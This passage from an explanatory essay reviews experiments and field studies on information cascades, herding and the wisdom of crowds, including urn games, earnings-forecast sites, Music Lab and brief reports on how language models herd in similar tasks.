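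In one treatment, the students moved one at a time, so the correct method was to add one's own number to the last entry. About 75% did so. But from the fourth move on, only 17% of entries were exactly right, because someone earlier had usually made a mistake that carried into every later entry. Watching others still raised the students' average earnings to £18.25, from the £16.99 they would have earned by relying only on their own numbers.

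In the other treatment, four students moved at a time. To answer correctly, the third group had to add up the second group's entries and subtract three times the first group's, because each of the four second-round entries already contained all the first-round numbers. About 35% of third-round entries and about 10% of later ones included such a subtraction. The errors compounded, and in the sixth and last round the average entry was more than 600 away from zero, although the correct answer was usually between 10 and 70 away. On average, first-round numbers affected the last entries about 20 times as strongly as they should have.

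Students in this treatment earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 if they had ignored everyone else. Even a student who understood the problem could go wrong, because the correct formula works only if the earlier students also used it. In one game, a student in the last round applied the formula perfectly and entered −2,046, when the right answer was −2.

The comparison suggests that experiments with a single queue can make people look better at learning from others than they are, because the correct method there happens to be one that people find natural. But Eyster and colleagues point out that adding numbers differs from judging a restaurant by its customers. The task might make the overlap unusually easy to see, or people might handle overlap better in a familiar setting.

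Other people's choices can also help when they contain no new information. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight guess over 20 rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Everyone could see every ball drawn. Some groups could also see one another's past guesses. Seeing these guesses should make no difference to rational people and should mislead people who double count, but the groups that could see them guessed right more often. Their members relied on others mostly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, so they probably benefited from each other's counting.

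### Trusting one's own signal too much

People also make the opposite error, giving too much weight to their own signal and too little to other people's choices. Eyster and Rabin cite an analysis of 13 experimental data sets, which found that people would have earned more by following their predecessors more often. Eyster and Rabin think people infer too little from others' choices, and doubt that many regard their own signals as special. The same person can make both errors by giving the crowd too little weight overall and its early members too large a share of that weight.

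This second error hurts the individual but, like the overconfidence described earlier, can help the group by making choices reveal more signals. Suppose each signal in the binary model is right 70% of the time, and everyone counts their own signal twice. A person who sees a lead of two for A, and whose own signal favours B, thinks the evidence is even and chooses B. She will be right only 30% of the time. But people now ignore their signals only once the lead reaches three, so an average of 6.4 people use their own signals instead of 3.4, and the crowd ends up right about 93% of the time instead of 84.5%.

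It helps naive people who report exact beliefs as well. If each person counts earlier reports at a fraction $k$ of their face value, every new report multiplies the weight of earlier signals by $1+k$ instead of 2. The first signals then dominate less, and the effective sample size approaches

$$\frac{2+k}{k}$$

This limit equals 3 when people take reports at face value, and rises to 21 if they give the reports only a tenth of that weight. More reports would not raise the limit, yet the crowd still eventually becomes certain.

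## Do people copy as the theory says?

In a laboratory, economists control who sees what and know everyone's private signal, so they can see when someone follows the crowd against her own evidence. Anderson and Holt ran the first such experiment on cascades, reported in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), and most later ones are variations on it.

### The urn experiment

Anderson and Holt used two urns. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. A throw of a die picked the urn for the round. Six students then took turns in random order. Each drew a ball, looked at it privately, put it back and announced to the others which urn she thought it came from. After the sixth announcement everyone learned which urn it was, and those who had named it earned $2 while the others earned nothing. Each group played 15 rounds, and 72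 students at the University of Virginia took part.

This setup is the binary model with signals that are right two times in three. With these urns, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have, and some settled on the wrong urn.

Anderson and Holt concluded that individuals "generally used information efficiently", but a student could do this without knowing any probability theory. When the signals are equally reliable, a student who counts the announcements along with her own ball and sides with the majority chooses the same urn as one who applies Bayes' rule.

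To test whether people were counting draws or using Bayes' rule, Anderson and Holt gave half the groups asymmetric urns, one with six *a* balls and one *b*, and the other with five *a* balls and two *b*. Drawing an *a* favours the first urn by only 6 to 5, while a *b* favours the second by 2 to 1. Three *a* draws and one *b* therefore slightly favour the second urn, although a simple count favours the first.

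Huck and Oechssler (1999) reanalysed these groups in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*. Bayes' rule matched 78.8% of the decisions, but the rule "follow your own signal" matched 71.8%. In the 79 decisions where Bayes' rule and counting disagreed, only 39 agreed with Bayes' rule, about as many as expected from coin tosses, and 52 agreed with the student's own ball. Practice made little difference. In the groups they compared, 84 of 108 decisions fitted Bayes' rule in the first two rounds and 89 of 108 in the last two.

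They also put a cascade problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course. Each of 63 students read a list of choices by imaginary predecessors, was told that all of them had decided rationally, and chose A or B for exam points. In two versions of the problem, the right answer was to follow the predecessors, and only 13 of 42 students did. In the third version, four people had chosen B, and the student had a signal for A that was slightly more reliable than theirs. The last three had copied the first, so the right answer was A. Sixteen of 21 students chose it, but only three gave the correct reason.

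In all three versions, however, the right answer had only a 51% to 54% chance of being the better option. The exam therefore shows that students can't do the fine arithmetic, but it is weak evidence of whether they would join a crowd that was clearly worth joining.

### Cascades in longer queues

In a queue of six people, a cascade can look permanent because the queue ends before the cascade breaks. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues therefore ran the game with queues of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (2007). The ball each student saw pointed to the right answer either five times in nine or six times in nine, and students earned $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. In theory, nearly every queue should have fallen into one cascade and stayed in it. All 322 queues entered a cascade, but only 25 stayed in their first one to the end.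 The average queue went through at least three cascades, and the 40-person queues whose balls were right only five times in nine went through more than seven.

Of the students who broke a cascade, 84% had drawn a ball that contradicted the crowd, so later students can learn something from a break. They can also learn a little each time someone follows the cascade.

The Virginia data give an idea of how much. According to Goeree and colleagues, students there went against a cascade more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it. Suppose the rates are exactly 25% and 5%, and the crowd has been choosing A. The chance that the next student also says A is then

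$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.95)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.75) \approx 0.883 \ \text{if A is right}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(0.95)+\tfrac{2}{3}(0.75) \approx 0.817 \ \text{if B is right}$$

Each follower multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of these numbers, about 1.08. One private ball would multiply them by 2, so about nine followers provide as much evidence as one ball. A student who breaks the cascade divides the odds by about 1.6, which outweighs five followers. Followers therefore provide little evidence, but more than the theory predicts, which is none.

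Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks with a model called *quantal response equilibrium*. In this model people make mistakes, more often when the mistakes cost little, and everyone allows for this when interpreting other people's choices. If a person's information gives A a probability $\pi$ of being right, she chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2\pi)}}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero she chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows her behaviour approaches that of the original model. For any positive, finite $\lambda$, a person whose signal contradicts the crowd is more likely to choose against it than one whose signal agrees, so every choice is informative. Goeree and colleagues proved that the social belief then eventually reaches the truth, even though the signals are bounded.

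In the experiment, the correction was slow. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right only about 21% of the time, but when a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. The last cascade in a queue was therefore right more often than the first.

### How much evidence does it take?

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), the analysis of 13 data sets that Eyster and Rabin cite, pooled just under 30,000 decisions from cascade experiments and found that people should follow others more often. Weizsäcker asked which choices would have earned the most given how the other participants actually behaved, rather than assuming, as the theory does, that everyone else was rational.

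For each situation, such as two earlier choices of A and a private signal for B, Weizsäcker counted how often the private signal was wrong. Someone who wants to be right should abandon her signal once the odds that it is wrong exceed 1 to 1. The average person did so only when the odds exceeded 2 to 1. In situations where following others was the better choice, people followed them only 44% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker reported that people in those situations earned 53% of the possible payoffs, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

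A threshold near 2 to 1 would also help explain why cascades broke so often in the long queues. The first person who should ignore her own signal has seen two choices against it. Her signal cancels one of them, so the odds that it is wrong are the odds given by a single signal. Goeree and colleagues varied the strength of that signal and ran one extra session with signals that were right three times in four.

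| Each signal is right | Odds that her own signal is wrong | Queues with one unbroken cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 of 172 |
| 6 times in 9 | 2 to 1 | 20 of 150 |
| 3 times in 4 | 3 to 1 | 28 of 30 |

The original theory predicts an unbroken cascade in almost every queue, however strong the signals are. In the experiment, cascades rarely survived when the case for copying was weak and almost always survived when it was strong. The bottom row comes from a single session with queues of 20, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the difference from the top row is very large.

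In a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that his method exaggerated people's reluctance to follow others. He had estimated the odds from the experiments' results, including how often the signals happened to be right. In a situation that came up only a dozen times, how often they were right is partly luck. For four of the experimental treatments, the estimates implied that the first person in the queue should contradict her signal, although it was the only evidence she had. When bad luck makes a good signal look unreliable, people who sensibly follow it seem to be making a mistake.

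To show the size of the problem, Ziegelmeyer and his coauthors simulated players who knew the true odds but sometimes made errors, as in the quantal response model. Such players should be evenly split when their signal has a 50% chance of being wrong. Under Weizsäcker's method, they seemed evenly split at 56% or 66%, depending on how error-prone they were.

The three then repeated the analysis using the signals' true reliability, which the experimenters had told the participants. Their data largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's and contained 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Half the people now abandoned their own signal when it had a 61% chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, down from 68%. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time and earned 87% of what they would have earned by always choosing best. When following their own signal was the better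 choice, they earned 93%.

The 87% sounds better than it is, because a coin toss is right half the time. If the best choice has a 65% chance of being right, someone who tosses a coin will earn, on average, 77% of what is attainable. The 87% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 53%, because random choices would have earned about 50% on the scale used for the 53%.

Luck in the draws may not explain the whole gap between the two analyses. Weizsäcker's web appendix includes a separate calculation for situations that came up more than 100 times, where luck should matter much less. The line fitted to those situations still implies that half the people abandon their signal only when it has about a 66% chance of being wrong. This is weak evidence, because a straight line is a crude fit to behaviour that probably follows a curve. Both analyses still reject the hypothesis that people judge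 the odds correctly, and they differ mainly in the size of the error they find.

Weizsäcker found that people learned from others more successfully after long runs of unanimous choices, and suggested that such choices were easier to interpret. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared situations where following others was equally valuable. In their view, people follow a unanimous crowd more readily because it is better evidence.

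The reluctance may be small in some settings. Ziegelmeyer and his coauthors report that in their own experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions in a single game, people hardly favoured their own signals. Agranov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by De Filippis and coauthors in which people overweighted their private signals only when these conflicted with what others had done, which is when a cascade either forms or fails to form.

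### When better-informed people follow the crowd

*Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) reports that people with unusually good signals had trouble leaving a cascade, the opposite of what we would expect if people lean towards their own signals. The experiment involved 96 students in Strasbourg. In each session, nine students formed an ordinary queue, with signals that were right two times in three. Seven others watched the queue and made their own guesses, using signals that were right four times in five.

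Urn A started with a 55% chance of being the right one, which ruled out ties. In theory, a single choice of A or two choices of B could start a cascade. The odds in favor of the urn chosen in such a cascade would be at most about 3.3 to 1. A better-informed student's own signal favored one urn by 4 to 1, so she should always have followed it.

Better-informed students received a signal that contradicted a cascade on 107 occasions, and they broke the cascade on only about a third of them. They broke it at least half the time when one option led by two or three choices, but less than one time in six when the lead was four or more. Some students also earned more for stating their beliefs accurately. Their confidence in the crowd's choice kept rising as the run of identical choices grew, almost as if everyone in it had followed their own signal.

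These students would have been wrong to follow the queue if its members had copied one another as the theory says. But the queue's members copied less than that. After a single choice of A, only 24% of those with a contrary signal went along with it, and when the lead was two, 64% did. The theory says that all of them should have copied. Their choices therefore revealed more than the theory allows. If we assume that students with a signal for A always chose A, three choices of A in a row put the odds on A at about

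$$\frac{55}{45}\times 2\times\frac{0.747}{0.493}\times\frac{0.88}{0.76} \approx 4.3$$

Each of the last two fractions is the chance that the second or third student would choose A if it was right, divided by the chance if it was wrong. Odds of 4.3 to 1 are just enough to outweigh a signal with odds of 4 to 1, so following a longer run of A was defensible. But the stated beliefs were still too strong. If three students had all followed their own signals, the odds would have been 9.8 to 1, more than twice as high.

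So cascades are fragile only if people believe the crowd is copying. These students may have overlooked the copying, as naive followers do, or they may have correctly noticed that there was little of it.

Seeing other people's choices can still help. In one version of the experiment by Agranov and colleagues described earlier, people saw only the balls they drew themselves. People who could also see the guesses of others in their group did significantly better.

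When the balls were private, people in groups of eight guessed about as well as those in groups of four. When everyone could see all the balls, the larger groups did better. Agranov and colleagues compare these results with a proof by Harel and coauthors (2021) that adding people to a group whose members repeatedly watch one another's choices does little to speed up its learning in the long run.

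### When the price moves too

In all these games, following the crowd costs the same however many people have already done it, but traders who buy shares raise the price for those who follow. Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that this price rise is enough to prevent simple cascades.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, and each trader has a signal that is right 70% of the time. A dealer always sets the price equal to the share's expected value, given all the trades so far. The first price is $50. If the first two traders buy, the dealer can infer that both had good signals, and the price rises to $70 and then to about $84. A third trader with a bad signal combines it with the two good ones and values the share at $70. She sells because the price is $84, whereas a diner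 with the same beliefs would join the crowd because the popular restaurant was still more likely to be the better one. Her trade reveals her signal, and so does every trade after hers.

The argument fails if traders know something about the market that the dealer doesn't. Avery and Zemsky also considered a market in which traders know whether there has been news about the company, but the dealer isn't sure. The traders then learn more from a run of purchases than the dealer does, so the price rises too slowly. A trader with a bad signal may think the share is still cheap and buy it along with everyone else.

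Cipriani and Guarino (2005) tested the simple case with students in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*. As predicted, the students rarely followed the crowd against their own signals. But they didn't always use their signals. Some chose not to trade, and others ignored their signals to trade against the market, selling after the price had risen or buying after it had fallen. These contrarian trades waste information just as herding does, because they don't depend on the trader's signal either.

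Students may behave differently from people who trade for a living. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran a cascade experiment without market prices and found that professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade judged the quality of public signals better than students did. In 2009 Cipriani and Guarino repeated their market experiment with 32 finance professionals. According to Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, only 46% to 51% of the professionals' decisions followed their private information as the theory required, and about 20% were part of cascades.

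Hansen and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, gave the same trading game to four language models that have since been superseded: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 Instruct 70B and Amazon Nova Pro. The models followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, and at most 9% of their decisions belonged to cascades, in which they traded against the market. They relied on their own signals even when the history of trades made it more profitable not to, although explicit guidance on making optimal decisions reduced this. Their behaviour also depended on irrelevant details. They made very few rational choices when red signalled a high value and green a low one. But Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, found that language models sometimes abandoned correct answers to reasoning problems after seeing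 other agents agree on a wrong one.

### Menus, kidneys and shares

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't see private signals, and people may make the same choice because they know the same things, as when many diners order a dish because it is good. Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) addressed this problem in *Observational Learning* with a randomised experiment in a Beijing restaurant chain. Some tables received a list of the five most popular dishes, some received a list of five dishes with no claim about popularity, and some received no list.

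Chance decided which list each table received, so diners with different lists should have known the food equally well on average. Telling diners which dishes were most popular raised demand for those dishes by about 13% to 20%. Naming some dishes without saying they were popular had no significant effect, so the increase did not come just from drawing attention to them. The effect seemed somewhat stronger among infrequent customers, who had more to learn, though the evidence was modest. Diners who saw the popularity list were also more satisfied with their meals.

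The experiment is good evidence that people learn from others' choices, but it doesn't show a cascade. Diners could have given some weight to the list while still relying on their own tastes and knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show what each would have ordered with different private information.

The kidney refusals mentioned at the start come from *The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2010), a study of American transplant patients. A donated kidney is offered to patients in the order of a waiting list, and each may accept or refuse it. A patient who learns that several people ahead of her have refused a kidney has reason to suspect that something is wrong with it. But some of them may have refused it for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a poor match for them.

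Zhang found that patients drew negative conclusions about a kidney from earlier refusals and so were more likely to refuse it themselves. This left good kidneys unused despite the shortage. In simulations, patients made better use of the available kidneys when they could also learn why others had refused. Knowing the reason lets the next patient judge whether a refusal is evidence about the kidney.

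Zhang could not assign refusals at random, the way Cai and coauthors assigned lists. If a kidney has a defect that every patient's doctor can see, all the patients will refuse it without copying anyone. Zhang's estimate depends on a statistical model to separate what patients learned from earlier refusals from what they already knew about the kidney. Estimates from financial markets have the same difficulty. In *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2014), Cipriani and Guarino applied a model with uncertainty about news, like Avery and Zemsky's, to a year of trading in the shares of one American company, Ashland. They estimated that on average 2% of traders were herding when they bought and 4% when they sold, though herding was much more common on some days. If the model is wrong about what traders privately knew, these percentages will be wrong too.

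## What happens to a group's estimate when its members see each other's answers?

In the cascade games, each person made one choice and couldn't change it. People who estimate a number can often revise it after seeing others' answers. Those revisions can change each person's error, the error of the group's average, and the spread of the answers. Researchers have disagreed about whether seeing others' answers helps or harms groups, partly because they measured different things among these three.

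### Five rounds in Zurich

Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students at ETH Zurich in groups of 12. Sitting in separate cubicles, the students answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question in five consecutive rounds. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers between rounds, on two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on two they saw everyone's earlier answers. An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and answers within 20% or 40% earned less. Students earned nothing extra for agreeing with the others, and nobody learned the truth until after the fifth round.

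Many students got the order of magnitude wrong. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average first answer up to 2,644. The median was 130. Lorenz and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the answers, which amounts to using the geometric mean, here 132. On this scale the average was closer to the truth than individuals' first answers in 77% of cases, compared with 21% for the ordinary average.

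Seeing other people's answers made the students' own much less diverse without significantly reducing the collective error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting the answers on the less crowded side of the truth. The count is six if the truth lies in the middle of the 12 answers and zero if they all lie on the same side of it. Seeing others' answers lowered the count by about one. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident in their own, compared with those who did not.

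Whenever a group's estimates converge on a wrong average that doesn't change, the true value ends up nearer the edge of their range. In the earlier concert-hall example, the estimates averaged 1,900 and the hall had 1,950 seats. If the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300, about 43% of them are too high. If the standard deviation shrinks to 30, only about 5% are too high, and a small panel drawn from the group will probably not include anyone who overestimates.

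The collective error did fall slightly, mostly when students saw the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to showing students the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean. Suppose two people answer 100 and 10,000. Their geometric mean is 1,000, but their ordinary average is 5,050. If both move halfway towards the ordinary average, they answer 2,575 and 7,525, and their geometric mean rises to about 4,400. The geometric mean of the first answers was too low on all six questions in Zurich, so raising it happened to help.

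On other questions, social influence would have made the group's estimate worse. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) modelled people drawn both to the displayed average and to their own first answers. They concluded that the group's starting point determines whether influence helps. In their model, the pull towards the ordinary average helps a group whose geometric mean starts well below the truth and harms one whose geometric mean starts above it.

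### Better answers from individuals

Farrell (2011), replying to the Zurich study in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that seeing others' answers had improved the students' own estimates and raised their earnings. Rauhut (2011), responding for the Zurich team in *Reply to Farrell*, said this was to be expected. By the diversity prediction theorem, the average individual error must fall if diversity falls and the collective error stays the same.

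Farrell's point matters to a student who wants a good answer, since she does better by looking at what others said. Rauhut and his coauthors were thinking of an outside decision maker who asks a team of experts and assumes that the truth lies somewhere among their answers. She is worse off if the experts have already influenced one another, because the range of their answers is less likely to contain the truth.

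The theorem also makes the students' extra confidence look more reasonable. They were rating their own answers, which had improved on average. They didn't yet know their scores, but they could sensibly expect that hearing from 11 other people had helped. Lorenz and colleagues treated the extra confidence as misleading because the group as a whole had not become more accurate.

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, such as how tall the world's tallest building is. Some students then saw the first answers of the 8 to 10 people in their group, discussed each question online for 90 seconds and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice on their own did not improve significantly on any. Discussion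 brought the answers closer together on most questions but did not consistently raise confidence.

Gürçay and colleagues concluded that sharing information had helped more than shared errors had hurt. However, their main tests compare the errors of individual participants, which can fall even if the group's average doesn't improve. They also found benefits when they ran these tests on the Zurich data. Using the Zurich team's definition of accuracy on their own data, they reached nearly the same conclusions as that team, and they saw no conflict between the two sets of data.

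A crowd can also combine discussion with independence by splitting into small groups that don't talk to each other. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2026) cites work in which the average of several small groups' consensus estimates was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's independent estimates. People within a group may share an error after talking, but the errors of different groups can still cancel out.

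### What moves the average?

Suppose person $i$ first answers $x_i$ and then moves a fraction $a_i$ of the way towards the group's average $\bar{x}$. The average changes by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i(\bar{x}-x_i) = -\operatorname{cov}(a,x)$$

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, the average doesn't change. Otherwise, it moves towards the answers of the people who change theirs least. This makes the average more accurate if those answers tend to be on the same side of it as the truth, provided the average doesn't move too far past the truth.

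Suppose the hall has 1,950 seats and two people guess 1,900 and 2,600, for an average of 2,250. If only the second person moves halfway to that average, the group's average improves to about 2,160. If only the first person does, it worsens to about 2,340.

Gürçay and colleagues found some evidence of the helpful pattern, in which accurate people revise their answers less than inaccurate people do. The most accurate person in each group changed her answer less than the others did on 75% of the questions, and the least accurate person changed hers more than the others did on every question. This is partly arithmetic, because someone far from the truth is usually also far from the group and has further to move.

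Some people can also have more influence than others, depending on who sees whose answers. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had equal influence; a centralised network, where a few people were prominent; or a control group. The groups' estimates became more accurate in the decentralised networks and tended to get worse in the centralised ones. A centralised group's average moves towards the first estimates of the few people in the middle, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether those estimates are right.

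Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that neither kind of network is always better. In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence $\omega$, and the group's final estimate is

$$\omega x_1 + (1-\omega)\bar{x}$$

If the first answers are spread evenly around the truth, giving one person's answer extra weight usually makes the group's estimate worse, because a single answer is less reliable than the average. But if a few huge guesses dominate the average, a typical person's answer may be closer to the truth. In the Zurich experiment, the average first answer for population density was 2,644, and the true figure was 184. Giving a third of the weight to someone who said 130 would lower the estimate to about 1,806, which is closer but still far too high.

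Almaatouq and colleagues tested this on data from four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich study and the one by Becker and colleagues. On most questions, the first answers had a long tail of high guesses. Centralised influence reduced the error on these questions and increased it on questions whose answers looked normally distributed.

These comparisons use the mean, which is a poor way to summarise such answers. The median of the independent answers on population density is 130, and using it gives no one extra influence. This weakens the result as an argument for letting a few people lead.

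### A thousand questions

The result of an experiment with only six or 16 questions may depend on which questions were asked. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 questions in 50 areas, such as the age of a celebrity or the breed of a dog. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people online. Some people saw no one else's answers. Others saw the three latest answers, the three given with the most confidence, or the consensus so far, which was the running median for numerical questions and the most popular choices for the rest.

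Simoiu and colleagues took the median or the most popular choice as the crowd's answer and ranked it against the answers of people who had not seen anyone else's. A rank of 66 means the crowd's answer was better than 66% of those individual answers.

| What people saw | Crowd's rank, numerical questions | Crowd's average error, numerical questions | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right |
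|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 22% | 72% |
| Three latest answers | 69 | 17% | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 16% | 71% |
| Consensus so far | 63 | 19% | 67% |

Seeing the consensus reduced the share of multiple-choice questions that the crowd got right. On numerical questions, the crowd's average rank got worse, but its average error shrank. These measures can disagree because a few questions with enormous errors can dominate the average error, while every question counts equally in the average rank. The harm to numerical estimates is therefore less certain than the harm to multiple-choice answers.

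Seeing the consensus did the most damage when the first answers to a question were bad. The first three people never saw anyone else's answers, so a bad start was due to luck. Crowds that saw the three latest or most confident answers seemed to recover from a bad start, but crowds that saw the consensus did not, even though they knew how many answers it was based on.

Copying at a fixed rate would produce a similar difference between showing people the consensus and showing them the latest answers. Suppose that the first three people report their own signals, each with a typical error of σ, and everyone after them gives 80% of the weight to the answers they see and 20% to their own signal. If they see the running average, the average of 100 reports typically misses by about 0.30σ. If they see only the average of the last three reports, it misses by 0.11σ, close to the 0.10σ for an independent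 group. An early error stays in the running average permanently, but it leaves the list of recent answers after three more people reply, and its indirect effects then fade quickly.

### Earnings forecasts

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysed 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings releases between 2012 and 2015. The forecasts came from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast the quarterly earnings per share of listed companies. The forecasters had experience of the task and some reason to care about the result, and about a third were financial professionals. The site recorded which pages each person opened, so Da and Huang could tell who had looked at the current consensus and other people's forecasts.

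Forecasters who had looked at others' forecasts were about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings than those who had not, for the same company and quarter. But the average forecast was less accurate when more people had looked. Da and Huang estimate that it would be 3.8 cents further off if everyone had looked than if nobody had. This is a large difference, since the average forecast's median error was only 3 cents.

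Both effects can occur together even if everyone uses the consensus perfectly. Suppose each forecaster's own evidence has a typical error of 10 cents, and the errors are independent. Ten people forecast without seeing anyone else's forecast, and their average typically misses by 3.2 cents. Ninety more people then see that average and combine it optimally with their own evidence, giving the average ten-elevenths of the weight.

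| | Typical error of each of the last 90 people | Typical error of the average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| They forecast without looking | 10 cents | 1.0 cent |
| They see the average of the first ten | 3.0 cents | 2.9 cents |

Each of the 90 people makes a much better forecast after seeing the first ten people's answers. But they all repeat most of the first ten people's error, and their own evidence has little effect on the final average.

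Da and Huang also compared forecasters who had looked at others' forecasts with those who had not, within each release. Those who had not looked produced the more accurate average 59% of the time, although their individual errors were larger in 54% of releases. The comparison favours them because they usually had more forecasts to average: only about 36% of forecasts in a typical release came from people who had looked. People with little information of their own may also be more likely to look.

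In 2015, Da and Huang ran an experiment with the forecasting site Estimize. For some companies, the site hid other users' forecasts and their consensus from randomly chosen users until they had made a forecast, but still showed them the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by someone who could see everything, so the two groups had the same number of forecasts. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, by about 0.2 cents, but their average was more accurate than the other group's in 62 of 103 releases.

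The evidence is good but weaker than Da and Huang suggest. They report a probability below 0.0001 of such a result if the two averages were equally accurate, but a fair coin tossed 103 times gives at least 62 heads about 2% of the time.

In the pilot for this experiment, which covered 13 of the releases, Da and Huang also compared people's blind forecasts with the ones they settled on after seeing the others' forecasts. In the 104 cases they analysed, people moved about halfway from their blind forecast to the consensus. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But individual errors were smaller after revision for ten of the 13.

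The blind average was closer for ten of the 13 stocks, but by half a cent or less for nine of them, and it was almost three cents further off for the drug company Gilead. Across all 13 stocks, both versions missed by about 23 cents on average. The pilot is therefore better evidence that blind forecasts usually make the average slightly more accurate than that they make it much more accurate.

These results led Estimize to hide the consensus from all users until they had made a forecast, starting in November 2015. Before the experiments, its average forecast had been more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time. In the year after the change, this rose to 64% for the same companies. The site no longer had a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the rise, but Da and Huang found an improvement even among releases with similar numbers of forecasts. The improvement was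 smallest for releases with more than 30 contributors.

Some Estimize users had much more influence than others, as in a centralised network. Da and Huang identified them by how often other users, especially influential ones, viewed their forecasts. The influential users were no more accurate than anyone else, but the consensus tended to follow them. When they forecast higher earnings than the consensus even though the share price was falling, the final consensus was less accurate.

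### Which songs become hits?

Earnings forecasts can eventually be checked against actual earnings, but a song's popularity has no correct answer. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) therefore needed another benchmark for their Music Lab experiments, in which more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. Each person entered one of nine separate groups, called "worlds". In eight of them, people saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. People in the ninth saw no download counts, so their downloads served as a benchmark for how appealing the songs were without social influence.

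Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads, so the experiment shows what happens when the same process runs several times. Popularity varied much more between the eight worlds than independent choices would explain, so a naive standard error computed from one world would be too small. Seeing download counts also made the songs' success more unequal. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Simoiu and colleagues summarise the results by saying that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

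Popularity moved closer to appeal as more people made their choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) divided the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, using a method that van de Rijt applied to the same data in 2022. The later downloads matched the independent ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when the songs appeared in a grid, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when the site listed them by popularity. People still used their own judgement of the songs, so good songs with an unlucky start could become more popular later. But the correlations remained well below 1, and the experiment can't show how much further they would have risen.

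Hashemi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 13 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each world, hundreds of copies of a single model, given varied personas, took turns reading song titles and lyrics and recommending songs. The models herded more than people on most measures. With only the counts visible, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's downloads did, and four times as far when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. Models that scored higher on a general capability index herded less, and three of these were slightly more predictable than people when the lists were ranked. But even the stronger models did not reliably correct early errors as people had. The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs and chose how many to try, while each copy of a model read the lyrics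 of exactly four.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) deliberately created the kind of early leads that had arisen by chance in Music Lab. On a website where users vote on one another's comments, they gave randomly chosen comments a single up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared. An up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote up and raised final scores by 25% on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, better quality can't explain the higher scores. The planted down-votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. A false early signal can therefore persist or disappear on the same website, depending on whether later readers are inclined to go along with it.

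## When polls and forecasts agree too closely, is it copying?

With election polls, we can check whether answers agree too closely, because sampling theory predicts how far apart independent polls should be.

### How far apart should polls be?

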